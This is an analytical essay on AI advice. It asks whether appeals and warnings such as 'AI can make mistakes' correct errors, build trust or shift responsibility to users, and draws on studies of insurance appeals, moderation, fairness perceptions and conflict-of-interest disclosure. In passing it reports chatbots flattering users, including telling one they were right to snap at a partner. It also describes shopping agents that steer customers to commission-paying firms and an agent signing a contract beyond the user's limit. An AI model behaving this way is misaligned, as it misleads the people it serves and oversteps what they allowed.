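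People want a chance to correct mistakes in decisions about them. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* (2024) reports that 91% of the 2,022 US adults surveyed wanted to be able to correct wrong data behind an AI's decision on a job interview. The survey didn't cover advice, where users supply most of the facts and can correct them by typing another sentence.

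A broader right is conceivable. Lyons and colleagues studied responses to a set of voluntary AI principles proposed by the Australian government. One principle stated that when an algorithm affects a person, there must be an efficient process for challenging its "use or output", and advice about an exit fee is an output. A law with that wording would also need to specify who pays. If the AI provider only had to review the answer and admit that it was wrong, the customer would get the correct fee in writing but still have to pay the £280 bill.

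## Do appeals correct mistakes and earn trust?

Appeals correct few mistakes, because people miss many errors and challenge only some of those they notice. There is little evidence that appeals earn trust, and one large experiment found that they didn't.

An appeal can correct the outcome for the person who made it, make that person feel fairly treated, improve the system for others, and change how carefully people rely on the AI. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot did not get Jake Moffatt any money back.

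Nearly all the evidence concerns decisions that institutions make about people, such as refusing a loan or removing a post. It applies to personal advice only by analogy, and it probably overstates how well appeals would work there, because institutions can reverse their own decisions.

### How much appeals repair

Someone has to notice an error, appeal it and win. The share of errors that appeals correct is therefore:

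share corrected = share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those upheld

Appeals can leave most errors uncorrected even when most appeals succeed, because people don't notice or appeal every error. Suppose, as an invented example, that people notice 50% of an AI's errors, appeal 20% of the ones they notice and win 80% of their appeals. Out of 100 errors, they would notice 50, appeal ten and get eight corrected.

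The provider could truthfully advertise that it upholds 80% of appeals, even though 92 of every 100 errors go uncorrected. Upholding every appeal would raise the number of corrected errors only from eight to ten. Doubling the share of errors that people appeal or helping them notice every error would, either change alone, raise it to 16. In this example, a provider would correct more errors by making them visible or making appeals easier than by hiring better reviewers.

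The share of errors corrected can understate what appeals achieve, because people are more likely to appeal expensive mistakes. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors cost £5 each and ten cost £200 each, a total of £2,450. If all eight successful appeals concern £200 errors, they recover £1,600, or about 65% of the total. Few people would spend an hour arguing over £5, so a low appeal rate can be sensible, but it leaves small, repeated losses, such as slightly overpriced groceries, without a remedy.

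Winning an appeal may not undo the harm either. If someone turned down a job because of a chatbot's advice, the employer has probably hired someone else by the time anyone agrees the advice was bad. If every error causes the same loss and the eight successful appellants recover half of their losses on average, appeals restore about 4% of the total loss.

### Records of real appeals

US health insurance has some of the best records of appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans. They often require the insurer's approval before treatment. According to KFF, a US health policy research organisation, patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2024, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 81% of the decisions appealed, or roughly one in ten of all refusals.

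Appeals were much rarer in plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the decisions appealed, so appeals overturned fewer than one refusal in 200. One likely reason appeals were rarer is that a Medicare Advantage refusal can hold up treatment, which gives the patient's doctor a reason to help with an appeal, while many refused marketplace claims are for care the patient has already had.

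Many refusals are correct, so these figures are shares of decisions, not of errors. They still show that an appeals process can reverse most of the decisions it reviews while changing only a small share of all decisions.

Social media companies handle far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain for free when their posts are removed or their accounts suspended. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. European Commission figures suggest that platforms reversed about 30% of the roughly 165 million decisions that users challenged internally in about the first two years of the Act. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes, while platforms make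 billions of moderation decisions a year.

People who take a second step may have stronger cases, so the gap between 30% and 52% doesn't prove that independent reviewers are fairer. Reversal rates are hard to interpret because a high rate can mean careless first decisions or a process that only people with strong cases use, while a low rate can mean good decisions or reviewers who uphold whatever decisions they see. Telling these apart would require reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

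There seem to be no comparable figures for AI advice, largely because users usually have nobody to appeal to. If an appeals process existed, its appeal rate could well be closer to the marketplace's than to Medicare Advantage's. Insurers send a letter when they refuse a claim, but a customer who gets a poor phone contract on a chatbot's recommendation isn't told that anything has gone wrong.

### When one appeal helps other people

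Moderation teams use appeals partly to learn about their own systems. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who work in online moderation, lists correcting errors and giving users a voice as purposes of appeals, and adds that appeals show how well users understand the rules. The repair arithmetic leaves out what teams learn from appeals. If a phone company's chatbot gives everyone the wrong exit fee, a single complaint could lead the company to correct it for thousands of later customers.

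Whether the company fixes a fault depends partly on how much the fault costs it. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 customers £240 each, a total of £240,000. If successful appeals correct 8% of those errors, the company refunds £19,200. Fixing the fault for £100,000 would cost less than the customers lose but more than the company pays in refunds. The refunds alone wouldn't persuade the company to fix it, though concern for its reputation or pressure from a regulator might.

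Complaints also give a provider a skewed picture of its mistakes, because people complain about errors that they notice and that hurt them. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they were right to snap at their partner, the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that they will rate the answer highly. A provider that learned mainly from complaints would improve its answers about fees but not reduce this kind of flattery, and might even increase it.

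An institution can also settle one case in a way that protects the system from scrutiny. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviews covered software that produces evidence, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Several interviewees were frustrated that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software. The defendant no longer faces that evidence, but nobody finds out whether the software is reliable, and prosecutors can use it again. Criminal evidence is a distant analogy for shopping advice, but a company that quietly refunds everyone who complains about its AI shopping agent could avoid similar scrutiny.

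### Whether people feel fairly treated

People often judge a decision partly by how it was reached, so an appeal might make them feel better treated even if nothing changes. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with outcome control, the ability to appeal or change a decision after it is made. In the study, 71 people in 23 small groups divided food and drinks, such as crisps and chocolate bars, which they then kept. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and a program proposed a division.

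Participants rated how fair their own share was on a scale from 1 to 7 three times: after seeing the result, after seeing how the program worked and what everyone had asked for, and after getting a chance to change the division. The last row of the table is an average calculated from the other two rows.

| | Result only | After explanation | After chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people who first found their share fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
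| 27 people who first found it less fair | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| All 71 people | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

The overall rise came from the 27 people who had first found their share less fair. Only five of the 23 groups changed the division, but the others also thought the result was fair after getting the chance to change it. Some participants said trying alternatives had convinced them there was no better split. The explanation alone did little to raise the average, because it showed some people that others had done better or worse than they had assumed.

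The second row probably exaggerates the improvement, because Lee and colleagues put people in that group for giving a low first rating, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The average for all 71 doesn't have this problem. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the chance to change the division came with a group discussion. Many participants said the discussion helped them understand what the others wanted, so talking may have mattered as much as having control.

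People who could change a result didn't always feel free to do so. In one group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third member pointed out that the giver would lose a lot of points, and the group left the division as it was. These groups still had more power than most people who appeal, because they could change the outcome without persuading a reviewer.

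Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested something closer to a formal appeal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had used software to turn down a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision and whether an employee checked cases where the software was unsure. They also varied what Kim could do about a refusal:

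- Kim could not contest it, because of time constraints.
- Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would decide again.
- Kim could ask for a different human to make a new decision from the original information.

Participants rated the process as fairer when Kim could contest the refusal, and the kind of appeal made no clear difference. The appeal option accounted for about 14% of the variation in these ratings that the other factors didn't explain. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received. Human checking had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, so keeping "a human in the loop" may not reassure customers as companies hope.

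Part of the effect of appeals is almost automatic, because one of the seven fairness questions was about the chance to correct the decision. Kim's appeal also raised other parts of the rating less. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero. So participants thought the process was better with an appeal, but still didn't think Kim had much of a say.

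Nobody in the study had lost anything, written an appeal or waited for an answer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation in which participants did write appeals, and the result was much less encouraging. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with having none. No form made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

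The two results may be compatible. Approving of an appeal on someone else's behalf is easy, but writing one to a large company may remind people how little power they have. Some people also used their appeals to object to automation, inconsistent enforcement or the purpose of moderation, and a reviewer who can only restore a post can't settle those complaints.

People also care about the quality of a review. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. A hearing and easier-to-interpret decisions narrowed the gap. But people seemed to see the human judge as fairer mainly because they believed a human would be more accurate and thorough. If so, a chance to be heard won't do much for people who think the reviewer will get it wrong.

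### From fairness to trust

People who think an automated system's process is fair also tend to trust the system. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, asked 58 people about automated loan refusals. Participants' ratings of the process's fairness and the system's trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't show that fairness causes trust, because someone who likes or dislikes automated decisions in general might rate both high or low. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small, and they didn't test an appeal.

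Appeals sometimes make a process seem fairer, and people who see a process as fair tend to trust it. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested directly whether appeals create trust and found no such effect. One experiment on content moderation can't rule out an effect elsewhere, particularly for a shopping agent with a simple refund policy, but it would be a mistake to assume one.

More trust would not always be good. Offering appeals might make a provider look fairer to people who had never used them, even if it rejected every case. Appeals make a provider more trustworthy only if they repair losses or give the provider a reason to prevent them.

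### Letting people change the answer first

People can also correct an AI before acting on its answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied this in three sets of forecasting tasks where participants could earn money for accuracy. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. The algorithm was imperfect, and earlier research had found that people often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do.

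Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts improved as a result. They still preferred an adjustable algorithm when the researchers allowed only very limited changes, so a little control was apparently enough to make them comfortable using it.

This worked out well because the algorithm was better than the participants. A small amount of control seems to be an easy way to increase reliance, and if it works for any adviser, it would also make people rely more on a bad one. For example, a shopping agent could let a customer change the delivery date or swap one of three suggested contracts, and the customer might feel in charge even though the cheapest contract never appears on the list.

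Changing a recommendation also differs from appealing it. A person who edits a drafted message before sending it can prevent the harm, but has to spot the problem first. An appeal comes later, when the consequences may have made the problem obvious. Editing suits messages, while appeals suit purchases that a shop can refund.

### Whether a safety net makes people careless

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an appeal option changes how carefully people follow an AI's personal advice. The fairness studies measured what people thought of a process, and Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts that people could change in advance. None let some users challenge bad personal advice and then compared how often those users followed good and bad advice.

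Appeals could plausibly make people less careful, because people take less care when someone else will cover their losses, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a chatbot's answer about an exit fee has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost the customer £240. The expected loss is £24, so a customer who values the ten minutes needed to check the contract at £5 should check it.

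Now suppose the provider offers an appeal and advertises that it upholds 80% of them. A customer who takes that as an 80% chance of getting the money back will expect to lose only £4.80 and decide that checking isn't worth £5. But if appeals correct only 8% of all errors, because people don't notice or challenge most of them, the real expected loss is still about £22, all of which the check would have prevented.

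If the refund were certain and automatic, customers could reasonably skip the check, because they would lose little. The danger arises when the refund process looks much more reliable than it is.

The closest evidence only loosely suggests that appeals would make people rely on AI more. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had first answered questions about their preferences accepted more good recommendations and more faulty ones. Being able to adjust an algorithm also made people more willing to use it. An appeal could have a similar effect if it makes people feel in control.

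The option to appeal could also make some people more careful. A customer who knows that a claim requires proof might save the chatbot's answer and compare it with the contract. A message saying "You can cancel this until 14 March" might prompt them to read the terms before then. The effect probably depends on what the provider says and when, so a vague promise of support could make people less careful, while a dated reminder could make them more careful.

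Researchers could test this with the measures they already use for warnings. They could give everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice, offer half of them a refund for mistakes, and compare how much of each kind of advice the two groups follow. Participants would need real money at stake. The most useful version would also run for several weeks, since people who have tried to claim a refund may behave differently from those who have only read about one.

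### What makes an appeals process credible

A credible appeals process starts by telling people that it exists. *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, one of Ranking Digital Rights' standards for judging technology companies, covers whether a company tells affected users about a decision and their ability to appeal. It also covers whether the company discloses when it doesn't allow appeals, how it reviews them and how long that takes. These criteria are about disclosure, so a company could do well on them by accurately describing a useless process.

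Who reviews the appeal also matters. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, report earlier research in which people saw a review by the original decision-maker as less fair than one by someone new. They also note that people tend to see slow and costly procedures as unfair. Yurrita and colleagues didn't find a clear overall preference for a new human reviewer, but the appeals they compared differed in more than the reviewer, because only the appeal to the same system let Kim add information. In an exploratory analysis, their participants did rate the human review as more ethical.

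For personal advice, asking the same chatbot to review its own answer is therefore a poor substitute for an appeal, even when the chatbot admits its mistake. A second AI might be quicker and cheaper than a human, and could work for a simple factual question, such as what the exit fee is. It would still need access to the contract and the power to issue a refund.

A reviewer who only checks whether a rule was applied correctly can't help someone whose complaint is about the rule itself. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required people to use their real names. An AI shopping agent could have the same kind of problem. If its instructions limit it to companies that pay a commission, a reviewer might find that it followed them perfectly, even though those instructions were the reason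 the customer paid too much.

A provider that wants people to trust its appeals process could publish how many appeals it receives, how many it upholds and how much money it returns. It could also have an independent reviewer check a random sample of its AI's recommendations and publish the error rate. Without the error rate, outsiders can't tell whether 80 upheld appeals represent most of the AI's mistakes or very few of them.

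Speed matters most when the customer has a deadline. Someone with 14 days to cancel a phone contract gets little from a review that takes three weeks, even if the reviewer is independent and fully agrees with them. The provider could decide before the deadline or agree to cover any loss caused by a late decision. For a small purchase, refunding the customer may be cheaper than arguing about who was at fault.

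## Do a warning and a right of appeal shift responsibility to the user?

A warning and a right of appeal shift some moral responsibility to the user, but only for errors the user could realistically have caught or corrected. Legal liability is separate and depends mostly on whose AI gave the advice.

### The case for letting users decide

Adults take small risks in their own lives without anyone's permission, such as buying second-hand bicycles or following tips from neighbours. If they know a chatbot makes mistakes and they can get a refund for a bad purchase, it seems patronising to say they shouldn't use it.

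Human advisers also make mistakes, and the fair comparison is with whoever the person would otherwise have asked, which is often a friend, an online forum or nobody. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the human advisers made false statements far more often than GPT-5.

Refusing useful help can also leave people worse off. Suppose a chatbot's recommendations save a customer £60 nine times out of ten and lose them £100 the tenth time. Someone who follows all ten gains £440, and someone who refuses them all to avoid the one loss misses out on that gain. Irlenbusch describes research in which people made too little use of both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were, perhaps because they didn't want to hand over the decision, which may be a reasonable preference.

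This argument is strong when the choice is a recipe or a purchase that is easy to return. It assumes that the user has accepted the risk, so it matters what a warning gets people to accept.

### What people agree to

Doctors ask for informed consent before an operation, meaning the patient understands the risks and alternatives and agrees freely. A patient who consents to surgery accepts that an infection may follow even if the surgeon does everything right, but doesn't agree to a surgeon operating with unwashed hands. Similarly, someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" may accept that some answers will be wrong despite reasonable care, but they haven't accepted answers based on a price list that the provider stopped updating a year ago.

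The notice also leaves out how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake might be. It would read the same whether the chatbot got one answer in 20 wrong or one in 2,000.

People often consent without much thought. Irlenbusch surveys experiments on a related decision, whether to share personal data. Privacy concerns had less influence on what people shared when they were making little effort, mentally tired or in a good mood. Some people avoided learning about the consequences when that would have been uncomfortable. In a large field experiment, consent forms that offered more information and control led people to allow more use of their data. Irlenbusch notes that they may have understood the consequences better or only felt reassured by the appearance of control.

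Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Someone who receives an AI-drafted message from their partner never saw the warning, and neither did a child who eats a dinner a chatbot planned. The argument that people may take risks in their own lives is therefore weaker for advice about relationships than for advice about phone contracts.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI

Some philosophers think people can rely on AI but can't trust it. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier, whose view Nguyen explains in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Suppose a colleague walks past a teacher's door at 11.55 every day, and the teacher takes this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't come one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the teacher could feel betrayed. Baier thought trust involves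 believing in the other person's goodwill. A chatbot has no goodwill, so on her account it can let people down but can't betray them.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion after comparing several theories of trust. People can have confidence in an AI, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But an AI has no feelings towards them, and nobody can hold it responsible, so Ryan calls the relationship reliance rather than trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes a similar argument about patients and medical AI.

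Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" arguably does this in a small way, because it attributes errors to the software and doesn't mention the company that built it.

One reply is that people who trust a chatbot really trust its provider. Nguyen attributes a view like this to Sanford Goldberg, who thinks people can hold designers to account when their products fail. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill, and a customer could trust a company in the same way.

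Nguyen doubts that this explains every case. Developers don't fully understand some of the systems they build, and a climber with an old rope cares more about its wear than about the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen proposes a second kind of trust, which people can have in objects. It means relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will work. Someone crossing a muddy field full of holes relies on the ground but tests every step, while on a pavement the same person trusts the ground and thinks about something else.

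On this account, warnings seem an awkward safeguard. They are meant to keep people questioning the AI, but much of the benefit of trusting a tool is not having to question it. In the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen describes buying whatever is on an online shopping list shared with a spouse, without checking the entries, and calls this kind of openness efficient and dangerous. A provider that designs a chatbot for quick, unquestioning use can't fairly blame users for not questioning it.

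*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) raises a further problem for Ryan's side: accounts that limit trust to agents also make it harder to distrust anything else, and people have good reason to want to say they distrust a shopping assistant. Whichever account is right, a company has to answer for the AI because the AI can't, but that isn't a reason to stop relying on the AI.

### Information that people can assess

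A provider can disclose a lot without deserving trust. Ryan quotes O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust while trustworthy people may fail to get it. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill also argued that extra information doesn't help people decide whom to trust unless they can assess it.

People can't assess what nobody discloses, but some disclosures are much more useful than others, as the experiments in Irlenbusch's survey show. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can put them off without protecting them. On a truck-sharing platform, drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of the call. In another experiment, advice that encouraged dishonesty had a similar influence whether or not people knew that it came from an AI.

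Explaining how a system works doesn't reliably make people more willing to use it. Learning how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics, for example, didn't make people more willing to accept it. But in forecasting tasks, people became less reluctant to use an algorithm as they learned how well it performed.

For the phone customer, a useful disclosure might be that an independent tester checked 500 of the chatbot's answers about exit fees last month and found 450 correct. The customer could then use the error rate to judge whether checking the contract is worth the time. They would still have to trust the tester, but they would have less reason to doubt one who earns nothing from the sale. There could be no comparable figure for messages to a partner, because there is no agreed way to decide which ones are correct.

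### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also affect the adviser. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew about the conflict. The study used human advisers, so its findings apply to AI providers only by analogy.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators and used six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about a metre away.

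Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, and in one group their advisers did too. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups saw a note under the suggestion disclosing this incentive.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
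|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the researchers disclosed the conflict, advisers raised their suggestions by $4. Estimators seemed to move only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that difference could be due to chance. Their errors grew, and their earnings seemed to fall, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

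The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. This coincidence helped nobody, because overestimates of some jars cancelled out underestimates of others. The students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the true values. This makes the jars an imperfect test of how much biased advice hurts people.

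The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports a later study in which people judged deliberately biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The wider theory of moral licensing is less secure. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a finding that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Those experiments didn't involve disclosure, so they cast doubt on one explanation of the coin-jar result but not on the result itself.

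Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, also tested the effect with house prices. The version in Cain's dissertation had 261 participants and used four houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' estimates less accurate, but when she combined her results with the originals, recipients earned less with disclosure.

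Ratings may not prevent biased advice when clients know about an adviser's conflict of interest. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes an experiment with 72 people in which clients could rate advisers from one to five stars and use the ratings to choose an adviser. Advisers earned a bonus if the client picked a particular jar. They favoured that jar when clients knew about the bonus, but showed no systematic bias when clients didn't.

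Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. In those experiments, people got feedback on the advice, could penalise bad advisers, or had advisers with a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that the experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Cain is defending his own work, but the objection fits everyday AI advice, because a customer may never learn that a cheaper contract existed.

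### Whether an AI provider would react in the same way

An LLM feels no guilt that a warning could relieve, and a banner beside the chat doesn't by itself change the model's answers. Any similar effect would have to come from the provider's staff. An employee who feels uneasy about recommending only companies that pay a commission might feel less uneasy once the page says "We may earn a commission." None of these experiments tested such employees, who may also worry about regulators, journalists and customers.

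Cain and Banker's simplest concern is that organisations may disclose a conflict of interest instead of removing it. Adding a notice costs a provider almost nothing and lets it keep its commissions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow bad advice, though this effect probably matters less with AI. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest recommended the worse of two prize draws. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed the recommendation, and with it 81% did. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to give in when they could decide in private or had time to think. Chatbot users usually have both privacy and time, and few would worry about implying that the software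 is corrupt.

Disclosure worked better when people could compare biased advice with unbiased advice, but only if they saw both at once, each was correctly labelled, and the biased advice was clearly biased. A chatbot could come close to meeting these demanding conditions by showing a recommendation that earns a commission beside an independent price comparison. Even where disclosure doesn't improve decisions, Loewenstein and colleagues think people are owed accurate information. A provider can therefore have a duty to disclose a commission and still be responsible for its effects.

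### Good advice and weaker judgement

Disclosure and appeals deal with errors, but AI advice might do harm even when it is correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that questions such as whether to leave a relationship depend on a person's values and on changing circumstances, so people need to revisit their answers. A confident verdict may lead them to stop too early. If people keep asking for verdicts, they may get less practice at living with uncertainty and reaching their own judgement, and they would have nothing to appeal because no single answer was wrong.

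Cheng and colleagues measured how often people ask an AI to judge or decide for them. They say they didn't measure these risks to autonomy and competence, and a rise in such requests doesn't show that anyone's judgement has got worse. They also cite an analysis of real conversations, where users sometimes gave higher approval ratings to exchanges the researchers considered disempowering, such as when the AI scripted a sensitive personal message word for word. This shows that people may like help that takes over a personal task, but not that they lose the ability to do it themselves. To test that, researchers could give a random half of a group an AI adviser for a year, then take it away and compare how both halves handle new problems.

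Taking advice doesn't always weaken judgement. People have always asked friends, parents and astrologers what to do. Someone who lets a chatbot choose a phone contract may have more patience left for a difficult conversation at home. Advice can also keep people involved in a decision. Irlenbusch reports research in which automated investment advice worked best when investors were free to ignore it.

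The evidence that AI can make people's judgements more alike is slightly more direct. Irlenbusch describes a study in which working with an AI made individuals more accurate but reduced the variety of their answers. This weakened the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be more accurate than most of its members' individual judgements.

Suppose nine friends are each right 70% of the time about which of two contracts is better, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If they all follow the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, each friend is right more often, but the vote's accuracy drops to 80% because they all make the same mistakes.

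In the study, advice tailored to each person preserved more variety. Personal choices may be different, because they often have no right answer for a group to find. It may not matter if thousands of couples cook the same curry, but more would be lost if they all apologised in the same words. Cheng and colleagues also worry that a few providers could gain too much influence over people's values, which no individual user could prevent by being careful.

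### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents, and it also works fairly well as a moral rule for AI advice.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask a general chatbot about an exit fee, and 100 of them get a wrong answer that costs them £240 each, or £24,000 in total. As before, checking the contract costs each customer £5 worth of time. Nobody knows which answers are wrong, so all 1,000 would have to check, at a total cost of £5,000. If the provider could spend £2,000 to make the chatbot look up the current fee, it should, even though each customer's check seems cheap. If only 100 customers asked, their checks would cost £500, and it would make more sense to leave the checking to them.

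This calculation assumes that customers check. If only a fifth of the 1,000 did, 80 of the mistakes would remain, at a cost of £19,200. If a provider knows that most people follow its chatbot's advice, it can't treat a check that few of them make as adequate protection.

The cheapest way to prevent an error depends on what caused it:

| Error | Who could usually prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
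| A phone company's chatbot misstates the company's own fee | Seller | Compare its answers with the contracts |
| A general chatbot gives many people an outdated fee | Provider | Look up the current terms |
| An AI agent signs a contract that breaks the user's limit | Provider | Block the signature until the user approves it |
| A chatbot leaves out companies that pay no commission | Provider | Include them |
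| A user doesn't mention spending two months a year abroad | Provider | Ask about travel |
| An AI-drafted message brings up an old argument | User | Reread it before sending |

A warning or a right of appeal can shift some responsibility for a mistake to the user. A warning such as "The exit fee is on page 2, and you can cancel until 14 March" makes the mistake easy to find and undo, so a customer who ignores it takes on more responsibility. "AI can make mistakes" shifts little responsibility because it hardly makes checking easier. An appeal shifts responsibility only if the customer can use it in time and the reviewer can repair the loss.

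How easily a user could check the advice doesn't always determine who is responsible. A provider that deliberately hides a commission is to blame even if customers could easily have compared prices. Checking is also harder for someone who reads the language poorly or is in distress, so the same notice can't make every user equally responsible.

Users are also responsible to the people their choices affect. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which people were treated more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine, but not if they had delegated it to another person. That leniency makes it tempting to blame the AI for a hurtful message to a partner. The provider may share the blame, but the person who sent the message still owes their partner an apology.
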